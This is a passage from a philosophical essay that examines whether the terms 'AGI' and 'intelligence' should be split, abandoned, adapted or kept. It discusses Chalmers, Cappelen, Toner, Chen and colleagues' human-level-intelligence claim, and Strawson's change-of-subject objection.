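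People can disagree about what a system can do without first defining "AGI". In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish but grants that it has lungs and warm blood, so he and the naturalist Linnaeus may disagree only about the word "fish". Greg Brockman did not define AGI precisely when he welcomed journalists to the AGI era, but someone could still have asked him what he expected Astra to do that sceptics thought it could not.

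On Chalmers's view, once two people agree on everything about AGI₁ to AGI₄, asking which of the four is *really* AGI is only asking how people use the word, or how they should. He admits that the answer sometimes matters a great deal, for example when a prize depends on whether the man in William James's example goes round the squirrel. OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft was similar, because some of its terms depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" also affect what people think of an act, however carefully a philosopher distinguishes their senses.

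The ban may also leave a disagreement about which ability deserves the most attention. For example, one person might think governments should prepare for AGI₂ and another for AGI₄. Subscripts don't settle this disagreement, but they make clear that it is about priorities.

### The intelligence explosion without "intelligence"

Banning a word can fail if the language has no other way to express what people disagree about. If "good" were the only moral word in English, people who gave it up would still have moral disagreements but could no longer state them. Chalmers roughly tested whether "intelligence" is such a word in 2010, when he restated one of the best-known arguments about AI without it.

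The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". One objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity, so it makes no sense to say that it will explode. Chalmers replaced it with two capacities, G and H, and three premises:

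1. Any increase in G brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems with G.
2. People can create systems that have more G than people do.
3. H is a capacity we care about, and large enough increases in G will raise it.

It follows that G will grow far beyond the human level, and H will grow with it, unless something such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop prevents it.

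To see how the growth works, let G(*x*) be the amount of G that a system *x* has, and let G′(*x*) be the largest amount of G in any system that *x* could create. The first premise says that if *a* has more G than *b*, then

G′(*a*) / G′(*b*) ≥ G(*a*) / G(*b*).

Suppose people create a system with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1. The premise implies that this system can create another with at least δ times *its* G, so after *n* generations G is at least δⁿ times the human level. With a gain of 10% per generation, G passes 100 times the human level in the 49th generation. If each gain is instead half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), G levels off at about 21% above the human level, and there is no explosion. Chalmers regards the first premise as the crucial assumption, and removing the word "intelligence" from the argument does nothing to support it.

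The restatement is more useful for clarifying the third premise, which connects G to H. G might be programming ability and H the ability to do science, wage war, or make peace. The original argument used "intelligence" for both, so a reader could easily assume that a machine with more of G would have more of everything else. Using two letters shows that the connection needs an argument, which may work for one choice of H and fail for another. Chalmers finds the connection more plausible for science than for happiness. He also points out that it can be indirect, since a brilliant designer who isn't happy might still be able to design happy systems.

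Programming ability would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, so people who deny that general intelligence exists can't dismiss an explosion on that basis. But people who expect one can no longer assume that it will include every ability. This supports splitting the term, and it suggests that "intelligence" is dispensable even in the argument that seems to depend on it most.

### A new word for an uneven profile

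The third premise matters because abilities that occur together in people may occur separately in machines. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) proposes dropping the usual sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence. It instead distinguishes "familiar intelligence", which resembles ours, from "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that few humans would show.

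The sequence assumes that systems can be ranked on one scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. They see no principled way to weight the many possible goals and environments. A system might score 3.56 under one model and get a very different result under an equally plausible one. The psychometric definition of AGI already has this problem, since GPT-5's total depends heavily on how assessors combine its ten scores.

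Familiarity comes in degrees and is relative to someone. Dogs, for example, are more familiar to us than octopuses are. A system can be outwardly familiar, if it acts as we do, without being inwardly familiar, which would require it to work as we do. Turing's imitation game tests only outward familiarity, and only in conversation.

The new terms are meant to change how people interpret test results. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that neither a bizarre failure on one task nor a high score on an IQ test is good evidence about a system's broader abilities. For example, an image classifier may mislabel a picture after someone alters it in ways no human can see, and critics often take such mistakes as proof that the classifier understands nothing. In response, Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers were responding consistently to features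 of the image that people miss. Humans also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

Any single score for intelligence involves arbitrary choices, such as how much each ability counts, but this matters less than critics of such scores suggest. A system that is better than another at every task scores higher under any weighting. Newer models often improve on most abilities at once, so people can frequently rank them without agreeing on the weights. Comparing models with humans is harder, because each is still better at some things.

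"Strange intelligence" also can't replace "AGI" in every use. It describes how a system differs from us, but not how much it can do. A strange system might be harmless, or it might be able to shut down a power grid. The term is a useful warning to people who interpret benchmarks, but it could not serve as a company's goal or a regulator's threshold.

### Grounds for abandoning a word

Abandonment is the process by which a word and its concept go out of use. Cappelen (2023) introduces it in *The Concept of Democracy* with an exchange from one of Oscar Wilde's trials. When a lawyer pressed Wilde to say whether a story was blasphemous, he replied, "'Blasphemous' is not a word of mine." Cappelen argues that in many contexts, perhaps most, people should abandon the words "democracy" and "democratic", though he has nothing against democracy itself.

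Cappelen gives four grounds for abandoning a word, and calls the case "perfect" when all four apply:

- There is a mismatch between what the word picks out and what its users, on reflection, want to talk about.
- The word gives rise to many verbal disputes.
- Using it has bad consequences, as with racial slurs.
- Better words are easily available.

People can abandon a term in some settings and keep it in others. Some people talk about "karmic energy" only in yoga classes. Similarly, someone might use "AGI" in casual conversation but refuse to put it in a contract.

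*Keep using “democracy” in political theory* (2025) opposes the proposal to abandon the word, focusing on its use in that field. Kazankov also defends keeping the word, and argues that a mismatch justifies abandonment only under fairly demanding conditions. Cappelen himself concedes that arguments from mismatch are usually inconclusive, because philosophers have no agreed method for determining what a word refers to. People can also often fix a mismatch by changing the word's meaning instead of abandoning the word.

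It is easier to argue against using "AGI" than against using "democracy". Most people would call Norway a democracy without hesitation, so users of that word share a clear example even if their definitions differ. Users of "AGI" have no such example, because they disagree about whether any existing system is a clear case.

### Whether "AGI" picks anything out

Cappelen's simplest example of mismatch is a word that refers to nothing. In the nineteenth century, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit. The planet did not exist, and astronomers gradually stopped using the name. "AGI" also applied to nothing in 2015, but this was not a defect, because the term named something people hoped to build. An argument for abandoning the term has to show that there is no such thing to build.

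Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, made such an argument on Bluesky in October 2025. She compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released. In her view, it is an outdated scientific concept that refers to nothing real, and a richer scientific account now explains anything it once explained. 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* quotes her post and describes the alternative of studying particular capabilities. A computer can have more or less memory, run faster or slower, and learn from better or worse data, and these don't combine into one general power.

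The comparison with phlogiston works best against general intelligence as a hidden cause, which is how some psychologists have understood *g*. Phlogiston was supposed to explain burning, and chemists dropped it when oxygen explained burning better. The comparison is weaker against Chollet's concept, because learning efficiency explains some things, such as why OpenAI Five was so brittle. It is also a measurable relation between experience and skill, so it doesn't depend on a hidden substance. Vallor could fairly count it as part of the richer account, but then science would have refined the old concept rather than discarded it.

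The physics blog 4gravitons replies that AGI makes sense as a product even if it doesn't make sense as a scientific goal. Word processing involves many separate abilities, and no science of "general word processing" unites them. Yet people know what a word processor is, and word processors transformed offices. AGI could similarly be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks, though not necessarily all of them, for people to use it instead of hiring someone.

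Julian Togelius, a computer scientist who works on AI and games, calls the economic definition of AGI the most defensible one he can think of in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading* (2025), but he rejects it because the list of economically important tasks depends on the technology people have. Monks once made a skilled living by copying manuscripts, and typesetting was a job until desktop publishing arrived. Togelius says that if AGI means doing most of the valuable tasks of the day, civilisation has reached it several times.

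A definition could refer to the tasks valuable on a fixed date, but then AGI would mean something different each year. Or it could cover every task that will ever become valuable, but then nobody could test for AGI without waiting decades. Togelius thinks a much-discussed concept should last longer than a year. That seems too strict, since economists measure inflation with a basket of goods that they update from time to time, and the measure is still useful. A basket of tasks could be useful in the same way, as long as people gave its date.

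The more serious difficulty for the economic reply is its assumption that a machine that masters one kind of intellectual work will soon master the rest. Astra did far better on FrontierMath than on AutomationBench. Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable, but these hardly support the assumption. If machines master the tasks one at a time over many years, there may never be a day when the product called AGI arrives. The economic reply therefore shows that "AGI" isn't an empty term, but not that it marks a clear event.

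### Damage done by the word

Even a word that refers to something can do more harm than good. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described AGI in 2026 as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. This vagueness was harmless while existing AI systems were narrow, because the term conveyed roughly the right idea and people did not need to agree on exactly what it meant.

Toner thinks the term "AGI" ran into trouble because AI capabilities turned out to be jagged. Machines have met some definitions of AGI and are well short of others. They might have met them all at about the same time if they had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a person. Toner notes that serious people announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others thought it was a decade or more away. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022,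 when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but not human-level in most senses.

This is Cappelen's argument from verbal disputes, and he adds that verbal *agreement* can be worse. Two people who agree to do X but mean different things by it may then do different things. Two governments could sign a treaty against AGI when one means a system that runs a civilisation and the other means a chatbot with tools. Each would then think the other had broken the treaty, or neither would notice that it had no effect.

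Someone could answer Toner that the differences between definitions matter less if machines that meet one soon meet the next, as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra suggests they might. If machines meet two definitions a year apart, a forecaster who predicts AGI "in the early 2030s" misleads hardly anyone, whichever definition the audience has in mind. This is a reasonable defence of loose talk about timelines, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide what to do during that year, or the forecasters whose survey answers differed by 69 years depending on the definition.

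Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are concerned with a different harm, the effect on research of treating AGI as its guiding goal, or "north star". They describe six traps, including the illusion of consensus. Another is "supercharging bad science", in which researchers can easily present any finding as progress because the goal is vague, and critics have trouble refuting them. For example, one research group claimed that its model showed signs of imagination because it could link objects to a wider visual scene.

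"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating an ethical or political choice as a technical one. A "goal lottery" occurs when money, prestige or luck determines what researchers aim for. The usual example is the race for top benchmark scores, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are unsure whether even the ARC tests do more good than harm here. "Generality debt" means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what the tool is for. They name it after technical debt, the software engineering term for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. "Normalized exclusion" means that some communities, academic disciplines and poorly funded researchers are shut out of choosing the goals.

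They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them, and involve more people in choosing them. They also consider keeping AGI as the goal and defining it better. They grant that Morris and colleagues' levels avoid some of the traps, and they can't rule out further improvements. But they argue that a single unifying goal conflicts with pursuing many, and that "intelligence" and "generality" will keep encouraging hype however carefully anyone defines them.

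Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that talk of AGI makes the six problems worse, and they don't measure how much of the damage comes from the word. Researchers also chase benchmark scores in areas where nobody mentions AGI. OpenAI has pursued AGI for years, using a definition that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise, and in that time its models have produced proofs that a computer can check. That is some evidence against a general decline into bad science, though mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because a proof is valid or invalid whatever anyone means by "AGI". The paper's argument is also about AGI as a goal, and researchers could drop that goal and still use the word to discuss other people's plans.

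### Better words, and what they cost

Critics of "AGI" have the most to offer on Cappelen's last ground, that people can do better. Togelius asks anyone who uses the term in an argument to replace it with something more precise, and warns that this may narrow the argument. He considers the term lazy because it lets people avoid stating which capabilities they mean, and misleading partly because it suggests a single event after which different rules apply. He accepts that people can argue for that view, but says they shouldn't use a word to imply it without arguing for it.

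Toner goes further and suggests replacements. She thinks people use "AGI" mainly for two purposes. One is to predict that AI still has a long way to go, and for this she would use a plain description, "AI that's far more capable than what we have today". The single word "superintelligence" would also do for now, because current systems are still well outside that cloud. The other purpose is to predict a sudden change in how the world works, and here she would have people name the milestone that they think would trigger it:

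| Milestone | Why it might change everything |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research and development | It could start an intelligence explosion |
| AI as adaptable as humans | People could lose jobs on a massive scale and never get them back |
| Self-sufficient AI, which needs no humans for energy or chips | It could dispense with people |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | People would have to treat it very differently |

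These milestones do what Chalmers's subscripts do, in words people can say aloud. Like the purpose-built terms of safety policy, each is tied to a reason for caring about it. The first milestone describes a system with a great deal of G but leaves open which other abilities would follow.

However, the milestones are less precise than they look. "As adaptable as humans" doesn't specify which humans, or what the system must adapt to. Toner says that concepts that seem clear from far away become fuzzy as machines approach them, and she expects this to happen to "superintelligence". It will presumably happen to her milestones too. They would still be an improvement, because each has a mechanism that people can examine. If an AI system does nearly all of a laboratory's research and progress doesn't speed up, researchers will have learned something even if they disagree about whether the research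 was "fully" automated.

The main drawback of giving up "AGI" is losing its lexical effect, the influence the word has apart from its meaning. Chalmers acknowledges using such an effect himself. He and Clark could have coined "e-belief" for what Otto's notebook contains and made all the same theoretical claims, but they used "belief", partly because that word already has a central place in how people explain behaviour. He also doubts that conceptual engineering would have attracted so much interest if its founders had called it "concept repair".

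"AGI" has influence of this kind. It attracts investment and the attention of people who might ignore a warning about "automated research and development". Toner answers that people who expect radical change should describe it vividly, for example as a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year, or one in which all the humans are dead. Such descriptions may well get attention, but they describe outcomes, and a warning is most useful before the outcome arrives.

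Toner and Togelius are most likely to persuade careful speakers to give up the term "AGI", and those speakers were doing the least damage with it. If they stop using it while the companies that sell AI systems carry on, the term will stay influential, but the people most likely to object to its misuse will have abandoned it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would reply that this influence is itself the problem, since it lets interested parties project whatever hopes or fears suit them onto AGI. That is a strong reason for researchers to keep the term out of their goals and claims. It is a weaker reason for them to stay silent when a company announces that AGI has arrived, because they can't dispute the announcement without using the term, if only to ask what the company means by it.

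Splitting the term avoids some of these drawbacks. Chalmers thinks it is fairly rare for a concept to be so defective that people should discard it, though some words are imprecise or ambiguous enough to be worth dropping. The four subscripted definitions of AGI support this, because each picks out something that someone has good reason to ask about. Most of the trouble comes from using one term for all four. Adding a qualifier would let speakers keep the term while showing which concept they mean, as Block did with "consciousness". "Economic AGI" and "learning-efficient AGI" are clumsy phrases, but journalists could use them, and a company that announced it had built one or the other would be telling people what to test.

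## Leaving the terms as they are

Qualifiers such as "economic AGI" are worth adding only if the plain term causes problems. People who would keep "intelligence" and "AGI" unchanged doubt that it does, for three different reasons. Some think the ordinary concept works well enough and that current systems already satisfy it. Others think intelligence is a real phenomenon, so its definition should come from research rather than from a proposal. Still others think very little depends on whether a system gets the label. Any of these views could be right even if the other two are wrong.

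### A verdict from the ordinary concept

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. They begin with a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Daily Nous's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary but think people can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

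Chen and colleagues argue largely by removing requirements that they think other people have added. Erika Johnson, in an account for the University of California, lists four that they reject. General intelligence doesn't need to be perfect, since experts make mistakes, or universal, since nobody can do everything. It also doesn't need to work like the human mind or surpass it. They also drop the requirements of a body and of independent goals. On their view, the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as something that answers accurately but only when asked, would still be intelligent.

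That leaves behaviour, which is also how we judge one another's intelligence. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation. In a 2025 study, judges comparing GPT-4.5 with a real person took the model for the human 73% of the time. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. In February, Chen and colleagues claimed only that current models had reached the first two tiers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, announced seven months later, is a plausible candidate for the third, though Chen and colleagues had already said that few humans reach that tier.

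They think people can use the existing concept of "intelligence" to find the answer, as long as they stop asking more of machines than of each other. They don't present any of this as a new meaning for the word.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had argued along the same lines in their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, claiming that the leading models had general intelligence "according to the everyday meanings of those two words". They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 machine that was slow and unreliable by later standards but still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer. In their view, the models were general because they could handle a wide range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input, and could follow instructions for tasks they had not been trained on.

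The essay also argues that people confuse what AGI should be with what it is, a complaint that comes close to an objection to conceptual engineering itself. But it recommends thinking of general intelligence as a scorecard with many dimensions, not as a yes-or-no matter, which is hard to reconcile with its title.

Agüera y Arcas still maintains that true general intelligence is here, according to Metacast's *The Next Leap for Intelligence*, a podcast summary from March 2026. But his reasons have changed. Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, describes his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* as arguing that intelligence is prediction, whatever material carries it out, and that it dates back to the first self-replicating molecules. Hardly anyone calls molecules intelligent in everyday speech, so his claim no longer rests on ordinary usage alone but also on a theory of what intelligence is.

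### The philosophers' objections

The most common objection is that behaviour isn't enough. Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, revived the example of a look-up table that stores a good reply to every possible input. It could do any task that can be done through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent. Maudlin grants that we infer other people's intelligence from what they do, but we also know that they are human. Similarly, a shopper can tell by looking that an apple was grown, but not once she learns that the shop is full of convincing fakes.

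This is a good objection to the informal definition, which the table satisfies. It is weaker against the rest of the argument, because Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence that accumulates and no single test as decisive. The table would be larger than the visible universe, but Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being that large. This assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

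In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We know that a model works by statistically optimised prediction of the next token (a word or part of one), and in his view this explains its behaviour without any appeal to intelligence. We have no such explanation for human behaviour. But if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely in terms of brain cells, people would presumably still be intelligent, so a full account of the mechanism can't by itself rule out intelligence.

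Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects to the definition on three counts. It is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just those that need intelligence. It is too broad because it doesn't distinguish intelligence from mimicry, much as "yellowish metal" doesn't distinguish gold from pyrite. It also lists effects of intelligence, such as mathematics and language, instead of its essence, which Feser takes to be forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He compares AI to stage magic. We know that even a convincing trick isn't real magic because we know what kind of method the magician uses.

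The charge of circularity is fair, but people can use a concept competently without a definition of it. The comparison with magic depends on Feser's prior view that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning. Someone who rejects that view has no reason to accept the comparison, and no improvement in a model's performance could change Feser's mind.

Other critics accuse Chen and colleagues of changing standards midway. Daniel Story points out that they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as bias in favour of humans. They can partly answer this, since a standard of "almost all" cognitive tasks lets them omit those that involve movement. Will Conner makes the harder objection that an oracle may be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent, which might require forming new goals in new situations. Elisa Freschi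 objects to how Chen and colleagues treat learning. They argue that models that need far more data than children may be just as intelligent, because a chess master who needed ten years is as good a player as one who needed one. That is true of skill at chess, but on Chollet's concept of intelligence the slower learner is less intelligent.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that "AGI" originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that anyone who claims AGI has arrived on the strength of benchmarks has redefined the term. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently. They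 also played down early AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which, unlike the Navier–Stokes problem, had stayed open mainly because they were obscure.

Both sides therefore claim to be defending the existing concept, and each thinks the other has tampered with it. In a comment on the Leiter Reports post *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote that the answer had been yes for more than two years. The next commenter wrote, "No, of course not." The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) answers yes in one sense and no in another, because it treats human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities. The ordinary concept clearly excludes calculators, but it doesn't seem to lead competent speakers to the same answer about language models.

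### Waiting for the science

People talked about water for thousands of years before chemists found out what it was. They didn't need to choose a definition, and any they had chosen would probably have been wrong. If intelligence is similar, redesigning the concept now could be a mistake, because research may show what the word has been picking out all along. (Semantic externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on the environment, gives this thought its theoretical backing.)

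*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes the assumption behind this hope. It uses the term "intelligence realists" for people who hold that a single process constitutes intelligence in every system, that science can discover this process, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all three claims and hold that intelligence is many different capacities, each tied to a kind of agent and its surroundings.

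Legg and Hutter's formal definition is the clearest example of realism:

Υ(π) = Σ *w*(μ) × *V*(π, μ)

Here Υ is the intelligence of an agent π, *V* is how well the agent does in an environment μ, and *w* is the weight of that environment. The sum runs over all environments, so the definition assumes that they can all go on one scale. Desert ants show why pluralists object. An ant crossing featureless ground keeps track of the distance and direction it has travelled and works out a direct route home, a method that would fail badly in a forest full of obstacles. Suppose we compare it with an animal that navigates by landmarks, using invented scores:

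| | Desert | Forest | Total, equal weights | Total, desert weighted 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Landmark navigator | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The ranking depends on the weights, so a realist has to show that something other than our preferences fixes them. Realists can reply that both animals are solving the same abstract problem, planning a route under uncertainty, and differ only in how they do it. Pluralists answer that "route planning" is an observer's description and that the two animals face different problems.

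The same division appears in AI research. Models improve smoothly across many tasks as developers make them larger, which suggests progress towards general intelligence to a realist but may only show a pluralist that developers have got better at the benchmarks. Melanie Mitchell, a pluralist, borrows a joke from the engineer Stuart Dreyfus about the first monkey to climb a tree claiming progress towards the moon. When a model suddenly becomes able to do arithmetic, realists tend to see a new capacity, while pluralists suspect that the test gives no credit for partly correct answers, which can make gradual improvement look sudden.

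Nobody has settled this debate, and Oldenburg and colleagues don't try to. Waiting for more results may not produce an agreed definition if researchers' assumptions about intelligence shape how they read those results. Pluralism, if true, would also make "intelligence" much less informative, because nearly every species that has survived copes successfully with its environment in some way. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists would find other properties more useful, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents.

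Their "realism" also combines the claim that intelligence is real with the claim that it is one thing. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the first could be true without the second. Jade is real, but mineralogists found that the word covers two different minerals. Scientists could likewise find that "intelligence" covers more than one thing, in which case waiting would end in splitting the term.

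Advocates of waiting are right that definitions chosen too early can mislead a field, as the focus on chess did. Their argument also supports using the science that already exists. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without consulting the psychologists who have studied it in people, although Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception. But researchers need some working concept in the meantime to decide what to study. The case for waiting is also much weaker for "AGI" than for "intelligence". OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work sets a goal and doesn't describe a natural phenomenon, so no discovery about minds could show that it was wrong.

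### AGI as a non-event

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2025 that AGI is not a milestone. They were responding to OpenAI's o3, which some commentators had called AGI. They didn't think this claim was crazy, but they thought it had no implications.

They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project. Nobody could doubt that the bomb had exploded, and its effects were immediate. They argue that AGI has neither feature, because no level of capability has special significance and because economic effects come only after businesses develop products, retrain staff and reorganise, which can take decades.

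They also distinguish a system's capability, meaning what it can do when someone gives it a task, from its power, which depends on what people let it control. A model might plan medical experiments, but it can't replace a medical researcher unless society allows it to experiment on people. On this view, a company that announces AGI has told us at most what its system is capable of. Whether the system is dangerous or transforms the economy depends largely on decisions people have yet to make.

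On their account, there are so many definitions because people care about AGI for its expected effects but want to define it by properties of the system, and the two are only loosely connected. Definitions based on effects can't be applied until the effects arrive. Definitions based on human-like inner workings are hard to test, and definitions based on benchmarks reward systems for passing benchmarks. If they are right, no new definition of "AGI" will give people what they want from the term.

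Several cases seem to contradict the claim that declaring AGI has no consequences. When AGI was a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, declaring it could have changed the two companies' rights. Declarations can also affect investment. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes claims about AGI as central to the industry's sales pitch, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that companies have enormous incentives to declare AGI and that a failure to deliver might burst a bubble. Definitions of AGI also affected the policy recommendations in Sarma and colleagues' wargames.

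These cases show that a declaration of AGI can have consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with how much we can learn from one, and their argument is stronger there. The reported trigger in the Microsoft agreement was a level of profit, so reaching it would have given us very little information about the machine. Their claim works best as advice that businesses and governments should not base plans on the announcement.

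Their argument doesn't extend to every label. They accept that AI might improve itself at an accelerating rate and want early-warning systems for that, but they point out that definitions of AGI don't capture it. A narrower term for that capability would be worth acting on, much as Toner suggests with her milestones. The argument for leaving "AGI" alone also holds only where people take the advice, because the term's meaning still matters wherever a contract or an investor relies on it.

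### Three ways a term can be defective

Vagueness, ambiguity and uselessness are different faults, and each takes different evidence to show, but critics often accuse "intelligence" and "AGI" of all three at once.

| Fault | What it means | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | One standard with borderline cases | People agree on the clear cases, and on what would make a case clearer, but hesitate in the middle |
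| Ambiguity | Several standards for one word | People who agree on what a system can do give confident and opposite verdicts |
| Failure of function | The word does its job badly | People communicate or decide worse with it than with an available alternative |

Vagueness is usually harmless. "Tall" has no exact threshold, and nobody proposes to replace it. Exact terms can also fail. A limit on computing power, for example, is exact but fails if it poorly predicts what models can do. Chen and colleagues are right that the lack of an exact threshold doesn't make general intelligence a bad concept.

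Ambiguity is a more serious objection to "AGI", and the evidence for it is fairly good. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (May 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he expected AGI around 2030, or possibly 2029. His Google colleague Agüera y Arcas had said in March that general intelligence was already here. By Chalmers's test, their disagreement comes from the word if they would largely agree about what the models can do once they stopped using it. That seems likely, since both must know a lot about the same models, though they might really disagree about what the models can do.

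"Intelligence" is ambiguous too, between skill and the ability to learn, but this rarely causes trouble when people are talking about one another.

Failure of function is the hardest fault to establish because it depends on what the term is used for. "AGI" works well enough as a name for a broad ambition. It worked badly as a contractual trigger, and it works badly in announcements, where readers can't tell what the speaker is claiming. The wargames are the closest thing to direct evidence. They show that definitions affect recommendations, but not that people would have chosen better without the word. A better experiment would give two groups of officials the same facts about a model, tell only one group that it is AGI, and compare their decisions. If the label changed the decisions without adding information, critics would have a much stronger case.

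### Sound concepts in new circumstances

A new case can also make a concept hard to apply even if the concept was not defective. A commenter on Leiter Reports compared "human intelligence" to "game", which Wittgenstein thought had no single definition. People use "game" without difficulty. But if aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock, we might argue endlessly about whether that was a game, and this would not mean that our old concept was defective.

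Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, call the appropriate response adaptation and distinguish it from amelioration, which means improving a deficient concept. Their main historical example is the mechanical ventilator. By the 1960s doctors could keep some patients breathing indefinitely although their brains showed no significant activity. Nobody knew whether to call these patients alive or dead, or whether surgeons could use their organs. A new concept, brain death, was introduced with its own rules. The concept of death had worked well before ventilators and needed no repair, and adding brain death allowed people to go on using the older concept much as before.

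Hopster and Löhr call this kind of disruption a gap, because no existing concept fits the new case. In an overlap, more than one concept fits. For example, some people might classify a future relationship with a robot as love, while others might deny that it is. In a misalignment, a familiar concept gives bad guidance. Their example is calling a language model an agent, which critics say lets the model's developers avoid responsibility. Sometimes the best response is to defend the old concept deliberately, which they call preservation.

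Hopster and Löhr concede that adapting a concept partly overlaps with improving it, but the two require different arguments. Someone who wants to improve a concept must show that it was flawed, while someone who wants to adapt it need only show that circumstances have changed.

"Intelligence" fits this description. The word worked reasonably well for everyday comparisons between people, whose abilities tend to go together, but machines can have some of those abilities without the others. Cave and Gatley would reply that the word served people at the bottom of the scale very badly, which is a reason to repair its use in schools. In talk about machines, people could keep the word's existing meaning and add new terms for the new cases, as doctors did with "brain death".

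"AGI" fits less well, because OpenAI had already tied the term to economically valuable work in 2018, before any machine put pressure on the older meaning. Still, Toner's point that the term's vagueness did no harm until machines came close does sound like a technological disruption. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would preserve the original meaning, robust competence in unfamiliar conditions. That would be reasonable, but it would be a revision for most people who now use the term, because they learned it with some other meaning.

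## Does a redesigned term still answer the old question?

Quattrociocchi and colleagues' complaint that people have declared AGI by redefining it repeats an objection Strawson made to Carnap in 1963. Strawson left open how useful Carnap's exact replacements might be in science, but thought they were no help to someone puzzled by an everyday concept, who wants to understand the concept they already have. As Thomasson (2021) explains in *Conceptual engineering*, Strawson held that laying down rules for a new concept typically changes the subject and leaves the old problem unsolved.

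Suppose a religious rule allows people to eat fish on fast days, and the rule dates from a time when "fish" included whales. A zoologist who points out that whales aren't fish hasn't shown that the rule forbids whale meat. The zoologist's concept is better for biology, but the people who made the rule were using a different one.

### An argument that changes its meaning halfway

"AGI" can go wrong in the same way, with more at stake. Consider this argument:

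1. If anyone builds AGI, governments will be justified in taking emergency measures.
2. This system is AGI.
3. Therefore, governments are justified in taking emergency measures.

Redefining "AGI" can make an argument invalid without changing its wording. Suppose people accept that any AGI justifies emergency measures because they understand "AGI" as Gubrud did in 1997, as a machine that could replace people in industry and war. If a laboratory then uses a newer definition to call its system an AGI, it doesn't follow that the system justifies emergency measures, because a system can meet the newer definition without meeting Gubrud's.

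A newly built system that met the learning-efficiency definition might be no more able than a newborn to run an army. A system could meet OpenAI's economic definition by doing most office jobs superbly and still be useless for the tasks that worried Gubrud.

The argument needs an extra premise to connect the two meanings. The premise could be that anything that is AGI in the new sense is also AGI in the old sense. It could also be the weaker claim that anything that is AGI in the new sense has whatever feature originally justified emergency measures. If the new definition is based on learning efficiency, someone might argue that a system able to learn any human skill will soon have learned the dangerous ones. If it is based on economic output, someone might argue that most paid work includes enough engineering and logistics to matter. Both claims are about machines and need evidence, which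 a definition can't supply.

The mistake can also make people too relaxed. Officials might learn that a system isn't AGI by the psychometric definition and wrongly conclude that it can't be AGI in Gubrud's sense either.

Hardly anyone would set out either argument in three lines. Someone may come across the premises years apart, for example by reading a warning about AGI in 2015 and an announcement of AGI in 2026. Because both use the same term, the reader can easily assume that the warning applies to the system announced.

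### Saying the same thing with a different meaning

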